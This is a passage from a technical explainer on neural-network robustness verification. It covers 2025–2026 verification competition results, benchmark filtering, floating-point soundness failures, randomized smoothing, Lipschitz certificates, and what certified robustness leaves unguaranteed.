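The July 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools and 3,373 instances in the regular track. α,β-CROWN won again, followed by vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Vibecheck was a new entry, and according to Ladner and colleagues, its two developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Another new entry, SuperSimple, finished ninth. It runs an attack and then computes linear bounds, without branching, because its developer wanted to know how much such a basic tool can solve.

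### What the benchmarks contain

One of the benchmarks still uses networks from ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system in the Reluplex experiments. Each network has 300 ReLUs but only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. The first verification runs on these networks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of about two minutes per instance. α,β-CROWN took about eight seconds on many of them, including six seconds to start up.

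The table gives α,β-CROWN's 2025 results on ACAS Xu and five other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs to the network | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
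| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

The image generators are large but easy to check, because only five numbers can vary. VGG-16, an older classifier for ordinary photographs, has far more inputs, but many of its instances keep most of those inputs fixed. The perturbations range from a single randomly chosen pixel to the whole image. When only a few pixels can change, most ReLUs receive almost constant inputs and stay stable, so the linear bounds are nearly exact. α,β-CROWN proved 17 of the 18 properties and found a counterexample to the remaining one. This does not show that it could prove robustness for VGG-16 when every pixel can change by 8/255.

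Other benchmarks keep the perturbations very small. One tests whether classifiers for indoor robots still recognise an object after the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the benchmark's 100 instances on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters.

The vision transformers are small but hard to verify, because a transformer combines information from all parts of an image by multiplying computed values, and such products are harder to bound than ReLUs. The developers of α,β-CROWN, who proposed this benchmark, cut the models to two or three layers and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. The models classify about 60% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly. The checks use ε = 1/255, an eighth of the common radius. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 125 of the 200 instances, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67.

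Even when two networks compute the same function, one can be harder to verify than the other. ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that every output stays the same but more ReLUs become unstable. On a benchmark that includes such rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of 220 instances, and no other tool solved more than 77.

### How filtering shapes solve rates

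Benchmark designers often remove easy instances, so a verifier's solve rate is not the share of ordinary images it can certify. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, they removed every image that basic linear bounds could prove robust. They kept some images with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the total, to catch tools that produce false proofs. For the vision transformers, they removed both the easily proved images and those for which a strong attack had found a counterexample.

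Suppose basic bounds prove robustness for 600 of 1,000 images and an attack finds counterexamples for another 200. A benchmark made of the remaining 200 contains only the hard cases. A verifier that proves 100 of these robust has a solve rate of 50% on this benchmark, although 700 of the original 1,000 images have a proof.

The choice of benchmark instances can also favour counterexamples. The CORA benchmark, which shares its name with the tool, has short time limits and includes networks not trained for robustness. On it, α,β-CROWN solved 153 of 180 instances, with 131 counterexamples and only 22 proofs. Solve rates are therefore useful for comparing tools on the same instances, but certified accuracy on an unfiltered test set better measures what verification achieves on typical images.

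The choice of benchmarks may also affect the ranking. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team, alone or with partners, proposed seven of the 25 benchmarks. No other tool recorded a result on one of the seven, which concerns the stability of a drone controller.

### Spreading the work over several GPUs

Memory also limits the size of network that can be verified, because verifiers based on linear bounds normally keep the network's weights and the coefficients of the bounds on a single GPU. One layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 GB for its weights alone. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) splits this memory load between two GPUs by adapting two methods used to train large models.

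Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and the coefficients across GPUs. For a network with one such wide layer, it cut peak memory from 26.8 GB on one GPU to 13.5 GB on each of two. In deeper networks, tight limits for the hidden neurons would require the GPUs to exchange data at every step, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used the looser interval bounds instead. For a six-layer MNIST network at ε = 0.02, the resulting lower bounds on the scores were still valid, but they differed from the single-GPU bounds by as much as 792 and were far too loose to be useful.

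Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the storage of the weights. Each of the two GPUs holds half of every layer's weights, and they reassemble a layer just before computing with it. The bounds were bitwise identical to those from a single GPU, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% for wide networks.

This second method saved no memory during branch and bound, which the hardest checks need. On the six-layer MNIST network, two GPUs used 1,541 MB each, compared with 1,537 MB on a single GPU. During branch and bound, the tool stores a separate set of adjustable slopes for each part of the problem. These slopes took about 1.5 GB, while the network's weights took 1.5 MB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes across the GPUs.

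### Why a proof can fail on a real computer

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it computed with exact real numbers. Computers usually store numbers in a 32-bit floating-point format, which keeps only about seven significant digits. They round after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations.

Suppose a neuron adds three numbers in order: an input x close to 1, then 100,000,000, then −100,000,000. In real arithmetic, the sum is x. In 32-bit floating point, neighbouring numbers around 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so x + 100,000,000 rounds to 100,000,000, and the sum is 0. If the computer adds the two large numbers first, the sum is x.

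Let the margin be this sum minus 0.5, and let x range from 0.9 to 1.1. In real arithmetic the margin is at least 0.4, so a proof of robustness is correct. A computer that adds from left to right gets a margin of −0.5 for every x in the range, so it always returns the wrong class. Ordinary networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, so their rounding errors are usually tiny and change the class only where the margin is close to zero.

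An attacker can create large errors on purpose, as Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) and Zombori and colleagues in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021). In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect where they are running, for example from the order or precision of the operations, and change their behaviour accordingly. A sum of three numbers can serve as a simple detector, since it returns x when added in one order and 0 in another. These networks misled every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested.

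Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output that the network would have in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if they always contain the output that the deployed network actually computes, whatever order of operations and precision the computer uses. None of the tested verifiers was practically sound. Because the researchers designed their networks to deceive verifiers, the result matters most to someone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier. It does not show how often normally trained networks have the same flaw.

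Rounding can also invalidate an assumption inside the verifier. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, so a verifier can find its range over an interval from its values at the two end points. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that the 32-bit version sometimes decreases, so its true range can extend slightly beyond those values.

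### Counterexamples that do not replay

The same problem arose in the 2025 competition. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another because the machines rounded differently, which they had not seen in earlier years. They therefore published two sets of scores. One accepts a counterexample only if it violates the property with no numerical error allowed when the organisers rerun it, and the other allows an error of 10⁻⁶.

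The choice greatly affected some results. On the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, the tool NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 instances had both. Under the exact rule, the organisers penalised none of NNV's answers, and it received the top score of 100 on this benchmark. Under the tolerant rule, they counted 19 of its proofs as wrong, and its score fell to 0. Besides its exact methods, NNV includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

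A tolerance slightly changes the property, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly finds a counterexample to the relaxed one. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the counterexample's input to lie exactly within the allowed region, and they ran every counterexample on a fixed version of the software. If the output misses a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to reject another tool's proof. They acknowledge that borderline cases may still come out differently on other systems.

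### Tests with known answers

Disagreements between tools reveal only some errors, because a false proof goes unnoticed if every tool misses the counterexample. This is a real possibility, since the best tools now rely on similar methods. Some benchmarks therefore consist of instances whose answers the designers know in advance.

SoundnessBench contains networks with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find, so every proof of robustness on it is false. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 instances. NeuralSAT found 30 and reported 12 false proofs, while CORA found none and reported 18. α,β-CROWN's developers had proposed the benchmark, which makes its perfect result somewhat less informative. The false proofs earned points under the exact replay rule but lost 150 points each under the tolerant rule. The organisers have since said they will consider using known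 answers to settle such cases.

The SAT ReLU benchmark builds on the link between networks and logical formulas that makes verification NP-complete. Its designer, Edoardo Manino, generated 50 formulas that can be true and 50 that cannot, and turned each into a network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula can be true. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100 instances. Three other tools solved between 18 and 59 and made no errors. SobolBox, which samples inputs instead of computing guaranteed bounds, gave 10 correct answers and 33 wrong ones.

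In May 2026, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues published a larger test, *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, with 225 instances that are robust by design but hard to prove robust. One construction uses pairs of ReLUs that receive the same number s plus different constants, such as ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s − 0.5). This difference is never negative, because the first ReLU always has the larger input. But if s lies between −1 and 1, interval bounds computed separately for each ReLU give a lower limit of −0.5 for the difference. A verifier can therefore fail to prove that a network with many such pairs is robust, even when the reason is obvious.

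Five verifiers ran on these instances with a limit of ten minutes each:

| Verifier | Proved robust | Wrongly reported as not robust | Undecided | Error or unsupported network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues confirmed robustness only by a numerical search for 22 of the instances, but none of the eight wrong verdicts was on these 22. They attribute many of the wrong verdicts to numerical tolerances. For some instances, they computed the exact distance to the nearest misclassification and set ε to 99.9% of it. The network is then robust by a narrow margin, and a tool that accepts small violations can report a counterexample that does not exist.

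A false proof is more dangerous, because a user may rely on it. Troxell and colleagues found a bug that produced such proofs when they set ε slightly above the exact distance, so that a counterexample did exist. A network is not robust if any one of the other classes can win. The verifier, which they do not name, checked these classes in turn but kept only the last result. If, say, class 3 could win but the last class could not, it reported the network as robust. The bug appeared only when a certain optional step was switched on, and the developers have since fixed it.

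### Sound rounding and checkable proofs

A verifier can protect its own calculations from rounding errors by rounding outwards, with every lower limit rounded down and every upper limit rounded up. In the earlier sum of x, 100,000,000 and −100,000,000, with x between 0.9 and 1.1, a verifier that adds from left to right and rounds outwards finds that x + 100,000,000 lies between 100,000,000 and 100,000,008. The final sum therefore lies between 0 and 8. This range contains both the exact sum and the rounded one, but it is much wider than the true range. As a result, the lower bound on the margin drops from 0.4 to −0.5, and the verdict changes from "robust" to "undecided".

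A verifier that uses outward rounding can also be wrong about the deployed network. If it adds the two large numbers first, it gets a range from 0.9 to 1.1 and reports a proof, but a deployed network that adds from left to right still returns 0. The verifier is theoretically sound, but to be practically sound it would need bounds that cover every order and precision the deployed system might use. Szász and colleagues argue that this takes significantly more computation.

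Guaranteeing floating-point soundness also slows verification. PyRAT's developers promise it only when the tool runs on a CPU, although they use GPUs to handle large networks. General-purpose software verifiers can model every rounding step of a program, but they do not scale to large networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports that practitioners use real-number models or testing instead.

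Bugs need a different remedy, and a simple one is to run the network on sampled inputs and compare each neuron's value with the limits the verifier computed for it. A value outside its limits reveals an error. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, includes such a test. The test needs little computation, but like any sampling it can miss errors.

A stronger remedy is a proof that a separate program can check. For the toy network of the previous section, the proof would list the three pieces of the square and give a lower bound on the margin for each. The checker would confirm that the pieces cover the square, that each bound follows from the network's weights, and that every bound is positive. It would not need to repeat the search for good splits and slopes, so it could be much simpler than the verifier and easier to inspect for errors. This check would have caught the bug that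 Troxell and colleagues found, because the proof would have lacked a valid bound for the class that could win.

A proof gets longer as the search grows, because branch and bound can create millions of parts and a complete proof would need a bound for each. A checker that avoids rounding must also calculate with exact fractions, which is much slower than GPU arithmetic. Kaulen and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal for the competition, and under the 2026 rules a tool that reports robustness still need not supply one. Even a checked proof does not cover rounding on the computer that runs the network if it treats the network's arithmetic as exact.

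## What do certificates based on random noise or bounded sensitivity guarantee?

A certificate is a proof, or a claim with a stated error probability, that the prediction stays the same within a given radius of one input. The verifiers described so far compute limits for every neuron, which restricts the networks they can handle. Two other methods avoid this. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and certifies the majority vote, while a Lipschitz certificate uses a single cap on how fast the network's scores can change. Both work for networks with hundreds of millions of parameters, mainly for ℓ2 balls. However, smoothing certifies only the vote, not the network's own prediction, and a useful Lipschitz certificate requires a network designed and trained for it.

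### Certifying a majority vote

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form. It builds a smoothed classifier g from any base classifier f. For an input x, g returns the class that f returns most often when Gaussian noise is added to x. The noise changes each number in x by an independent random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

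Suppose f returns class A with probability p_A on noisy copies of x, and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g returns class A for every input within an ℓ2 distance of less than

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

from x. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of this function. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so r = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

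The formula holds because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap heavily, so the behaviour of f around one limits its behaviour around the other. Take the case of two classes, where p_B = 1 − p_A, and let an attacker move the input from x to x + δ. Cohen and colleagues asked which base classifier with the same p_A at x would return class A least often around x + δ. The answer is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. After the move, this worst classifier still returns class A with probability

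Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, a move of length 0.5 leaves class A with at least 61% of the vote, whatever f looks like inside.

The proof uses nothing about f except these probabilities, so it applies to any architecture. Proving a larger radius would require knowing more about f, because for any perturbation longer than r, some base classifier with the same probabilities would make g change its answer.

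### Converting between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii

An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 guarantees only a small ℓ∞ radius. If each of d numbers changes by ε, the ℓ2 distance is ε√d, so the largest ℓ∞ ball inside an ℓ2 ball of radius r has radius r/√d. For the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, 0.64/√3072 is about 0.012, or 3/255. Covering the common ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and with σ = 0.5, class A would need about 99.97% of the vote to reach it.

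For a fixed ℓ2 radius, the ℓ∞ ball that fits inside the ℓ2 ball shrinks as the image gets larger. Smoothing is usually tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, whose images have 150,528 numbers at the standard resolution. At that size, an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 contains an ℓ∞ ball with a radius of only two thirds of a brightness step.

Converting an ℓ∞ guarantee into an ℓ2 guarantee also loses a lot. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, so a proof for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031, however many pixel values the image has.

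### What sampling adds to the guarantee

No one can compute p_A exactly for a large neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most common class as A.
2. Classify a fresh and much larger set, often 10,000 or 100,000 copies, and count how many f assigns to A.
3. Use the count to compute a lower limit for p_A that is correct with probability at least 1 − α. One minus this limit serves as the upper limit for p_B.
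4. If the lower limit is above one half, return class A and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

If α = 0.001 and 9,000 of 10,000 copies fall in class A, the lower limit for p_A is about 0.89, and the radius is 0.61 instead of 0.64. With only 90 of 100 copies in class A, the radius would be below 0.4.

Even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt about p_A. If all n copies fall in class A, the lower limit is α^(1/n), so the radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, this gives the following caps:

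| Noisy copies | Largest radius the procedure can certify |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |

At an error probability of α = 0.001, there is at most a 0.1% chance that the random draws of noise lead the procedure to return a radius within which g is not constant. If someone certifies 1,000 images this way, the expected number of wrong certificates is at most one. When the lower limit is correct, no perturbation in the ball changes the output of g, so α is not the fraction of perturbations that succeed.

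A deployed system also has to estimate the vote for each prediction. It can use fewer copies for this, and it abstains when the vote is too close. In one ImageNet test by Cohen and colleagues, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can often make the system abstain by choosing a perturbation just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie, but the system will rarely return a wrong class.

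### The base network stays fragile

Smoothing does not change the weights of f, and the certificate does not cover f. In the example, f gives a different class for up to a tenth of the noisy copies, and it may also misclassify the original image. If a developer certifies g and then deploys f alone to save time, the certificate no longer applies. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) point out in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* that modern classifiers often have almost no accuracy left under attack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

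The vote is more stable because the noise is far larger than the attack. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.5, the noise vector has a typical length of about 28, over 40 times the certified radius of 0.64. The theorem is valid for any classifier, but a network not trained on noisy images will misclassify many of them, which lowers p_A and with it the radius. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) show in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet drops sharply when training did not include noise.

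Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images. More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, noise with σ = 0.25 gave 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy fell to 44%, and certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12%.

### Denoising before classification

Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to recover pictures from noise, to remove most of the noise before an ordinary classifier labeled the image. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so it also holds for the two models run in sequence. Together the models had 857 million parameters, but neither needed further training. Certified accuracy on ImageNet reached 71.1% at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best. A single denoising step worked better than the usual long sequence,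 probably because each further step adds new noise and destroys information about the original picture.

The method did less well at large radii, with a certified accuracy of 13.1% at radius 3. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace part of the problem to the denoiser, which misjudges the noise and so gives the classifier images unlike those it was trained on. They searched for the noise that most misled the classifier after denoising, then trained the classifier on the resulting images. This gave certified accuracies of 74% at radius 0.5, 64% at radius 1 and 29% at radius 3, the highest among the ImageNet results discussed here. Training on ordinary denoised images gave 68%, 59% and 22%. These figures come from only 100 images, so the 74% has a standard error of more than four percentage points.

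Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one network to serve as both the denoiser and the classifier. On 500 ImageNet images, the network's certified accuracy was 64.0% at radius 0.5 and 51.2% at radius 1.

Certification took 1 minute 41 seconds per image for this network on one GPU. A smaller version with fewer noisy copies took 6 seconds and still reached 62.6% at radius 0.5. In the same comparison, denoising followed by classification took almost four minutes, and a variant with repeated denoising and extra votes took 52 minutes. The noisy copies are independent, so several GPUs can share them, but the total computation stays the same. At the 110 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues needed, certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong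 and colleagues, 2026). Researchers typically test smoothing on 1% of these images, according to *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023).

### Fewer samples for a weaker guarantee

Park and colleagues replace the sampling with a second network that predicts the result of the vote from the clean image. They compare its predictions with real votes on a separate set of calibration images to derive a safety margin, which they subtract from every later prediction. One pass then yields a radius, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing. The error probability now covers the choice of images as well as the noise, so it holds for a random new image from the same source as the calibration images but no longer bounds the risk for each particular image.

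*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports a similar trade-off. Ordinary smoothing needed 2,000 passes per ImageNet image and certified 70% of the images at the small radius of 0.14. A quicker substitute test approved 56% with 51 passes, 50 of them for the majority vote. It guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will be approved even though an attack has changed their prediction, but the rate could be higher for inputs of one class. When the slow certificate checked everything the quick test rejected, the approved share rose to 72% and the number of passes to 829.

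### Noise inside the network

PixelDP, a forerunner of randomized smoothing, can add noise after the first layer instead of to the image. The proof then requires a limit on how far a change to the image can move that layer's output. Without this limit, training can make the layer's output so large that the noise has little effect.

Self-attention, the combining step in a transformer, has no cap on its sensitivity for unrestricted inputs, and Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the resulting problem in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*. When they added noise after the first attention block, accuracy stayed at the noise-free level for every amount of noise, and they could certify nothing. They therefore added the noise right after the layer that turns image patches into vectors, because this layer is linear and its sensitivity is easy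 to limit.

The usual proof for Laplace noise, one of the noise types Yan and colleagues used, requires a cap on the sum of the absolute changes, but their networks trained well only under an ℓ2 cap. Converting the ℓ2 cap directly loosens the bound by a factor of √d, about 111 for the 12,288 numbers at that layer. Yan and colleagues avoided the conversion with a proof that works from the ℓ2 cap.

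### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

With a cap on the sensitivity of the whole network, a certificate needs no noise at all. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving its input by a distance t never changes its output by more than Kt. If the margin at x is m and its Lipschitz constant is at most K, the margin stays positive everywhere within a distance of less than

r = m/K.

The toy network from the section on how verifiers work has the margin 0.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is 0.5 at the input (0, 0). The margin changes fastest where both ReLUs are on and it equals 0.5 − 2x₁, so K = 2 and the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.5/2 = 0.25. This is the largest possible radius, since the margin reaches zero at (0.25, 0).

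Finding the smallest valid K is too hard for a large network, but the product of the layers' constants gives a simple upper bound. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Both linear layers in the toy network have the constant √2, and the ReLUs never increase a distance, so the product is 2, which in this case is the smallest valid K.

The product of the layers' constants is usually much larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. But the product is 10 × 10 = 100, which makes the certified radius 100 times smaller than it could be. These errors multiply with depth, so the bound is almost useless for most ordinary networks.

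Developers therefore control the constant during training. The main tool is the orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Each orthogonal layer has a constant of exactly 1, and so does any sequence of them. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses these matrices to build networks with up to two billion parameters. An ordinary training step would leave a matrix no longer orthogonal, so the method multiplies the matrix by a small rotation instead. It approximates the rotation to save time and restores exact orthogonality after each pass through the training data.

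The rest of the network must also stay within the cap. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of convolutions. It also leaves out self-attention.

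On CIFAR-10, the best LipNeXt network had a clean accuracy of 92.7%. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42). Its training data included images generated by a diffusion model. On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter version had a certified accuracy of 41.2% at 36/255. A second version, trained for larger perturbations, had a certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network.

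Smoothing still certifies more ImageNet images than LipNeXt. At radius 1, the network of Lei and colleagues has more than twice LipNeXt's certified accuracy. At a radius of about 0.14, the smoothed classifier tested by Zargarbashi and colleagues reached 56%, compared with 41.2% for LipNeXt, although they allowed an error probability of 5%. That classifier needed 2,000 passes for each certificate, while LipNeXt needs one.

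### Comparison with exact verification

The table compares both kinds of certificate with exact verification by branch and bound.

| | Exact verification | Randomized smoothing | Lipschitz certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual norm | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| What it certifies | The network itself | The majority vote | The network itself |
| Certainty | Proof | Stated error probability | Proof |
| Cost per image | Seconds to minutes, sometimes with no verdict | Usually 10,000 to 100,000 passes | One pass |
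| Network size | Up to a few million parameters in most image benchmarks | Hundreds of millions of parameters | Up to two billion parameters |
| Requirement for useful results | Operations that the verifier can bound tightly | Good accuracy on noisy images | Special architecture and training |

The earlier caveat about rounding applies to both proofs in the table. Only exact verification can also produce a counterexample, so if smoothing abstains or the Lipschitz radius is too small, the classifier may still be robust at that input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that Lipschitz methods can be ten times faster than smoothing but often certify smaller radii.

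For a network already in use, the choice of method also depends on what the developer can change. Exact verification can check the existing network if the network is small enough. Smoothing can keep the existing weights, but the developer must replace each single prediction with a vote over predictions on noisy copies of the input, and may need to add a denoiser. A Lipschitz certificate with a useful radius normally requires training a new network.

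## What does a robustness certificate leave unsaid?

A prediction with a robustness certificate can still be wrong. It can also change when the object turns or fog appears, and the certificate does not cover unchecked inputs. If the certified radius is too large, it includes inputs whose true class is different, and an unchanged prediction is wrong for those inputs. These gaps remain even when the verifier has no bugs or rounding errors. Critics conclude that certificates offer little security, while defenders regard them as a minimum requirement for any safe classifier.

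### Constant but wrong

A program that answers "cat" for every image is robust at every input and every radius. Cullen and colleagues give a similar example for randomized smoothing, in which the base classifier returns the same class with probability 0.75 regardless of the image. With noise of σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every image a certified radius of about 0.34.

Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so the program that always answers "cat" would score 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. But images in everyday use have no labels, so a user sees a prediction and a radius without knowing whether the prediction is right. Suppose a verifier proves that a network's prediction is constant around 50 of 100 test images. If 45 of those 50 predictions are correct, certified accuracy is 45%, and one in ten certificates is for a wrong prediction.

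### Certificates for manipulated images

Cullen and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem: a certificate at an input x may be for the correct class or a wrong one. They infer that the existence of a certificate by itself gives no information about whether someone has attacked x.

Manipulated images can still receive certificates. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) produced such images in *Breaking certified defenses* using the Shadow Attack. The attack allows perturbations larger than the certified radius but penalises rough textures and colour shifts, so the perturbation looks like a faint, smooth shadow. Against a smoothed classifier, it pushes many noisy copies of the image towards the same wrong class, which makes the vote more one-sided and the certified radius larger.

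On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the attacked images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for unmodified images. On ImageNet, the attacked images had slightly larger radii at the lowest noise level but clearly smaller ones at σ = 1, averaging 0.64 compared with 1.04 for unmodified images. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained to make ℓ∞ proofs easier. At ε = 8/255, the eight larger networks correctly classified and certified an average of 28.8% of the unmodified images, and misclassified and certified an average of 32.7% of the attacked ones.

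All these certificates can be true, because every image within the radius around the attacked image gets the same wrong class. The attack succeeded because it moved the original image by more than that radius. Cullen and colleagues suggest that manipulated images may tend to have smaller radii, since they often lie near a class boundary. They call this only a heuristic, and the CIFAR-10 results contradict it.

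The theorem holds, but the inference from it is too broad. Suppose attackers can move an image by at most 0.5, and the image that reaches the classifier has a certified radius of 0.6. The original is within 0.5 of the received image, so it lies inside the certified radius and the attack has not changed the predicted class. With a certified radius of 0.3, the original could lie outside it, and the argument would fail. Mangal and colleagues prove in general that if attackers can move an input by at most ε, an input with a certificate of radius ε cannot be a successful adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction is constant in this case, but add that it may have been wrong before any attack.

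A certificate can also be evidence that a prediction is correct, though it doesn't prove it. In the example of 100 images, 45 of the 50 certified predictions were correct (90%), compared with 35 of the other 50 (70%). Mangal and colleagues cite evidence of a similar pattern in networks trained for robustness, which tend to be more accurate at inputs where they are locally robust. This pattern may help to rank ordinary inputs by risk, but it is a poor defence against someone who designs images to be certified, as Ghiasi and colleagues did.

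Certificates can even help an attacker. No counterexample exists inside a certified ball, so an attacker who knows the radius can skip that region. Once the attacker has found a misclassified image, the certificate for that image shows how far they can move it back towards the original without correcting the misclassification. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this information to find smaller adversarial perturbations than comparable attacks did, and recommended keeping certificates confidential.

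### From test images to new images

Developers want to know whether a network is robust at every input that matters. As *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out, no formal description of those inputs exists, so developers usually check robustness at the images in a test set instead.

Statistics justifies this step if the test images are independent random draws from the same source as the future ones. Let v be the certified accuracy on n test images. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the certified accuracy over the whole source is at least

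v − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, the deduction is 12.2 percentage points with 100 images, 3.9 points with 1,000 and 1.2 points with 10,000. A certified accuracy of 60% on 100 images therefore supports only a claim of at least 47.8%.

Mangal and colleagues prove that if an attacker perturbs every new input by up to ε, accuracy cannot fall below the certified accuracy over the source. This is because each input that counts towards certified accuracy has a correct prediction that no such perturbation can change. They also assume that these perturbations do not change the input's true class.

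The resulting guarantee is an average and does not identify which new images are safe, so a system that needs to know must check each image as it arrives. Mangal and colleagues think only Lipschitz certificates are fast enough for this. The system can withhold its answer when the check fails, but an attacker can exploit this by perturbing images until the system stops answering.

The guarantee also applies to only one set of weights. Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random parts of training. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of just 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images with a robustness proof at ε = 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. A developer who retrains a network with the same code must therefore verify it again.

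Le and Cao compared this spread with the improvements in eleven papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points. The comparison is a useful warning, but Le and Cao found the largest spread at only one radius, and they trained their networks in the ordinary way. Networks trained to be certifiable may vary less.

Picking the best of the ten networks is also risky, because its score may be high partly by chance, depending on which images were in the test set. Le and Cao split their 100 test images into two halves and compared the networks' scores on each. On MNIST, the correlation between the two sets of scores was above 0.96 at every radius. For networks that detected frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, it was as low as 0.31. The Mars networks' scores mostly differed by only about six percentage points, or three images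 out of 50, so chance may explain much of the weak correlation. Testing the chosen network on new images would avoid the problem.

### When the source changes

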